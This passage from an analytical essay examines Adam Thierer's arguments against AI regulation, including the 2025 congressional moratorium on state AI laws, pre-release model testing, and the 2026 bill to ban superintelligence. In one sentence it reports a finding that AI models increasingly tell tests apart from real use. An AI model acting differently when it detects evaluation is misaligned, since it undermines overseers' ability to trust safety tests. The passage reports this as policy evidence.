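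The book allows precaution against extreme threats, and Thierer applied that exception to some uses of AI. He wrote that lethal autonomous weapons pose "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" risks that may require some precautionary regulation, and that the same might be true of pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. For AI in general, including possible superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), he kept the permissionless default and called pauses "futile". He gave little weight to the argument that even an uncertain catastrophe might justify caution. His reasons were mostly practical: rival countries would not stop, a global regulator would fail, and mass surveillance to enforce a ban would itself be dangerous.

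These reasons are strongest against a worldwide ban. In the invented example, a test that binds only American companies will not halve the chance of disaster if a Chinese company releases the same product untested. But many possible harms would come from one company's model, for instance if it helped a customer make a weapon. Testing that model reduces that danger whatever other countries do.

Thierer also argued that computing power is harder to control than uranium, because software is intangible and people can do AI research on home computers. That is true of much research and of models that anyone can download, but much less true of training the most powerful systems. An article that Thierer co-wrote in 2026 cites a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI construction between 2025 and 2032. Governments can find and inspect data centres on that scale, although agreeing on what to inspect would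 still be difficult.

In May 2024 Thierer compared fears about AI to earlier technopanics, meaning intense public and political reactions to a new medium or technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) described 2023 and 2024 as "banner years" for technopanics about AI. The comparison is a useful warning against exaggeration, but it cannot establish that a particular fear is exaggerated. In the MySpace debate, Thierer could use surveys and arrest records to check the fear against what was happening to children. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than any yet built.

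### The "learning period" and Congress

That same month Thierer proposed that Congress temporarily block certain new AI rules. The R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* offered two precedents: a 1998 law against discriminatory taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial spaceflight. Thierer (2024) presented the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June in *Testimony for the JEC Hearing on AI and Economic Growth*.

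Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, argued for a moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025. By the end of March, legislators across the country had introduced more than 900 AI bills that year, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He argued that small companies could not keep up with so many definitions and duties, and that a pause would give them room to grow and let policymakers find out which problems were real. Existing laws would still apply.

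The precedents are weaker than they look. The 1998 law postponed taxes, and delaying a tax rarely causes irreversible harm. The 2004 law limited rules meant to protect people on board spacecraft, who had accepted the risk, while the government kept licensing launches to protect everyone below. People harmed by an AI system may never have agreed to use it. The tax moratorium was also temporary at first, but became permanent in 2016.

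The proposal's scope matters more for the book's exception. Thierer wrote that "at a minimum" a moratorium should stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, the most advanced systems. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to guard against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Thierer had reasonable grounds for wanting one national rule for such systems. But no national rule existed, so his minimum would have removed the laws aimed at the worst cases without replacing them.

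A moratorium on new rules is also probably not the best way to learn about rules. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, state laws such as Colorado's, which requires risk assessments for AI used in hiring and housing, had given policymakers early models to study. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) want regulatory institutions that constantly "observe, learn, and adjust". A duty to report accidents, for example, would give regulators evidence they would not get from a moratorium.

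Congress soon took up a version of the idea. A clause in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states and localities from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on 14 May by 29 votes to 24 (IAPP, *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*). Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that putting it in a budget bill could let it pass the Senate without the 60 votes that legislation often needs there. The House passed the bill on 22 May. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

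Thierer's part in this is better documented than most claims of think-tank influence. He published the idea a year earlier, sent it to the committee that later wrote the clause, and testified before one of its subcommittees the day before the House vote. According to IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, the arguments for the clause "echo" an article he wrote with Kevin Frazier. But Thierer told a reporter that he wrote none of the bill's language, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. His proposal also covered new federal rules, which the clause did not. The record supports the conclusion that he supplied and promoted the idea, but it does not show that the clause would have been absent without him.

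Shared vocabulary is much weaker evidence. *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, from the technology trade association NetChoice, calls for grounding AI policy in "permissionless innovation". That places NetChoice on Thierer's side of the debate, but it could have taken the phrase from many people.

Supporters kept trying to ban state regulation of AI. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) described a plan to attach the ban to the annual defence bill, and a leaked draft that would have enforced it through executive power. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

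### Checks before release

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, testified at the same May 2025 hearing as Thierer. In the institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, she said that harms to children, workers and privacy were "no longer theoretical". She argued that social media had shown how hard it is to regulate a business model once it has taken hold. This extends the objection about irreversible harm, because withdrawing a product can become politically impossible even when it is technically easy.

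Researchers concerned with more extreme dangers want developers to test models before releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. It reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is good evidence that testing can change what a company releases without keeping the product off the market. The report also found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. That makes passing a test less reassuring and weakens the case for any law that treats a pass as proof of safety.

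The R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026) introduced an August discussion with Thierer by noting that employees at several leading AI companies were calling for a greater government role. Thierer's long-standing warning that large companies can afford rules that drive smaller ones out of business applies here. A requirement limited to the few developers of the most powerful models would avoid much of that problem.

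Thierer did testify to Congress in 2026, but about media and telecom rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “The Telecommunications Act of 1996”* (2026), he asked for old rules to expire, citing his 2007 article on broadcasting. He warned that the FCC might turn into a "Federal Computer Commission".

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development with no fixed end date, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), predicting severe damage to economic growth, national security and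 free speech.

The argument in Thierer's book applies fairly to the bill, since an open-ended pause restricts far more than a requirement to test. Thierer and Thielman were less persuasive when they accused Sanders of contradicting himself. He had earlier proposed that the public own half of the leading AI companies, and they pointed out that a pause would shrink the profits he wanted to share. They were right about the profits, but a legislator who believes that superintelligence could be catastrophic has good reason to accept less revenue, and whether that belief is correct matters far more than whether his bills are consistent.

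Thierer does not expect Congress to settle the matter soon. After Democrats won both chambers in November, he predicted in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that they would prefer investigations to a comprehensive AI law. He also expected states to keep adding their own rules, starting with chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing.
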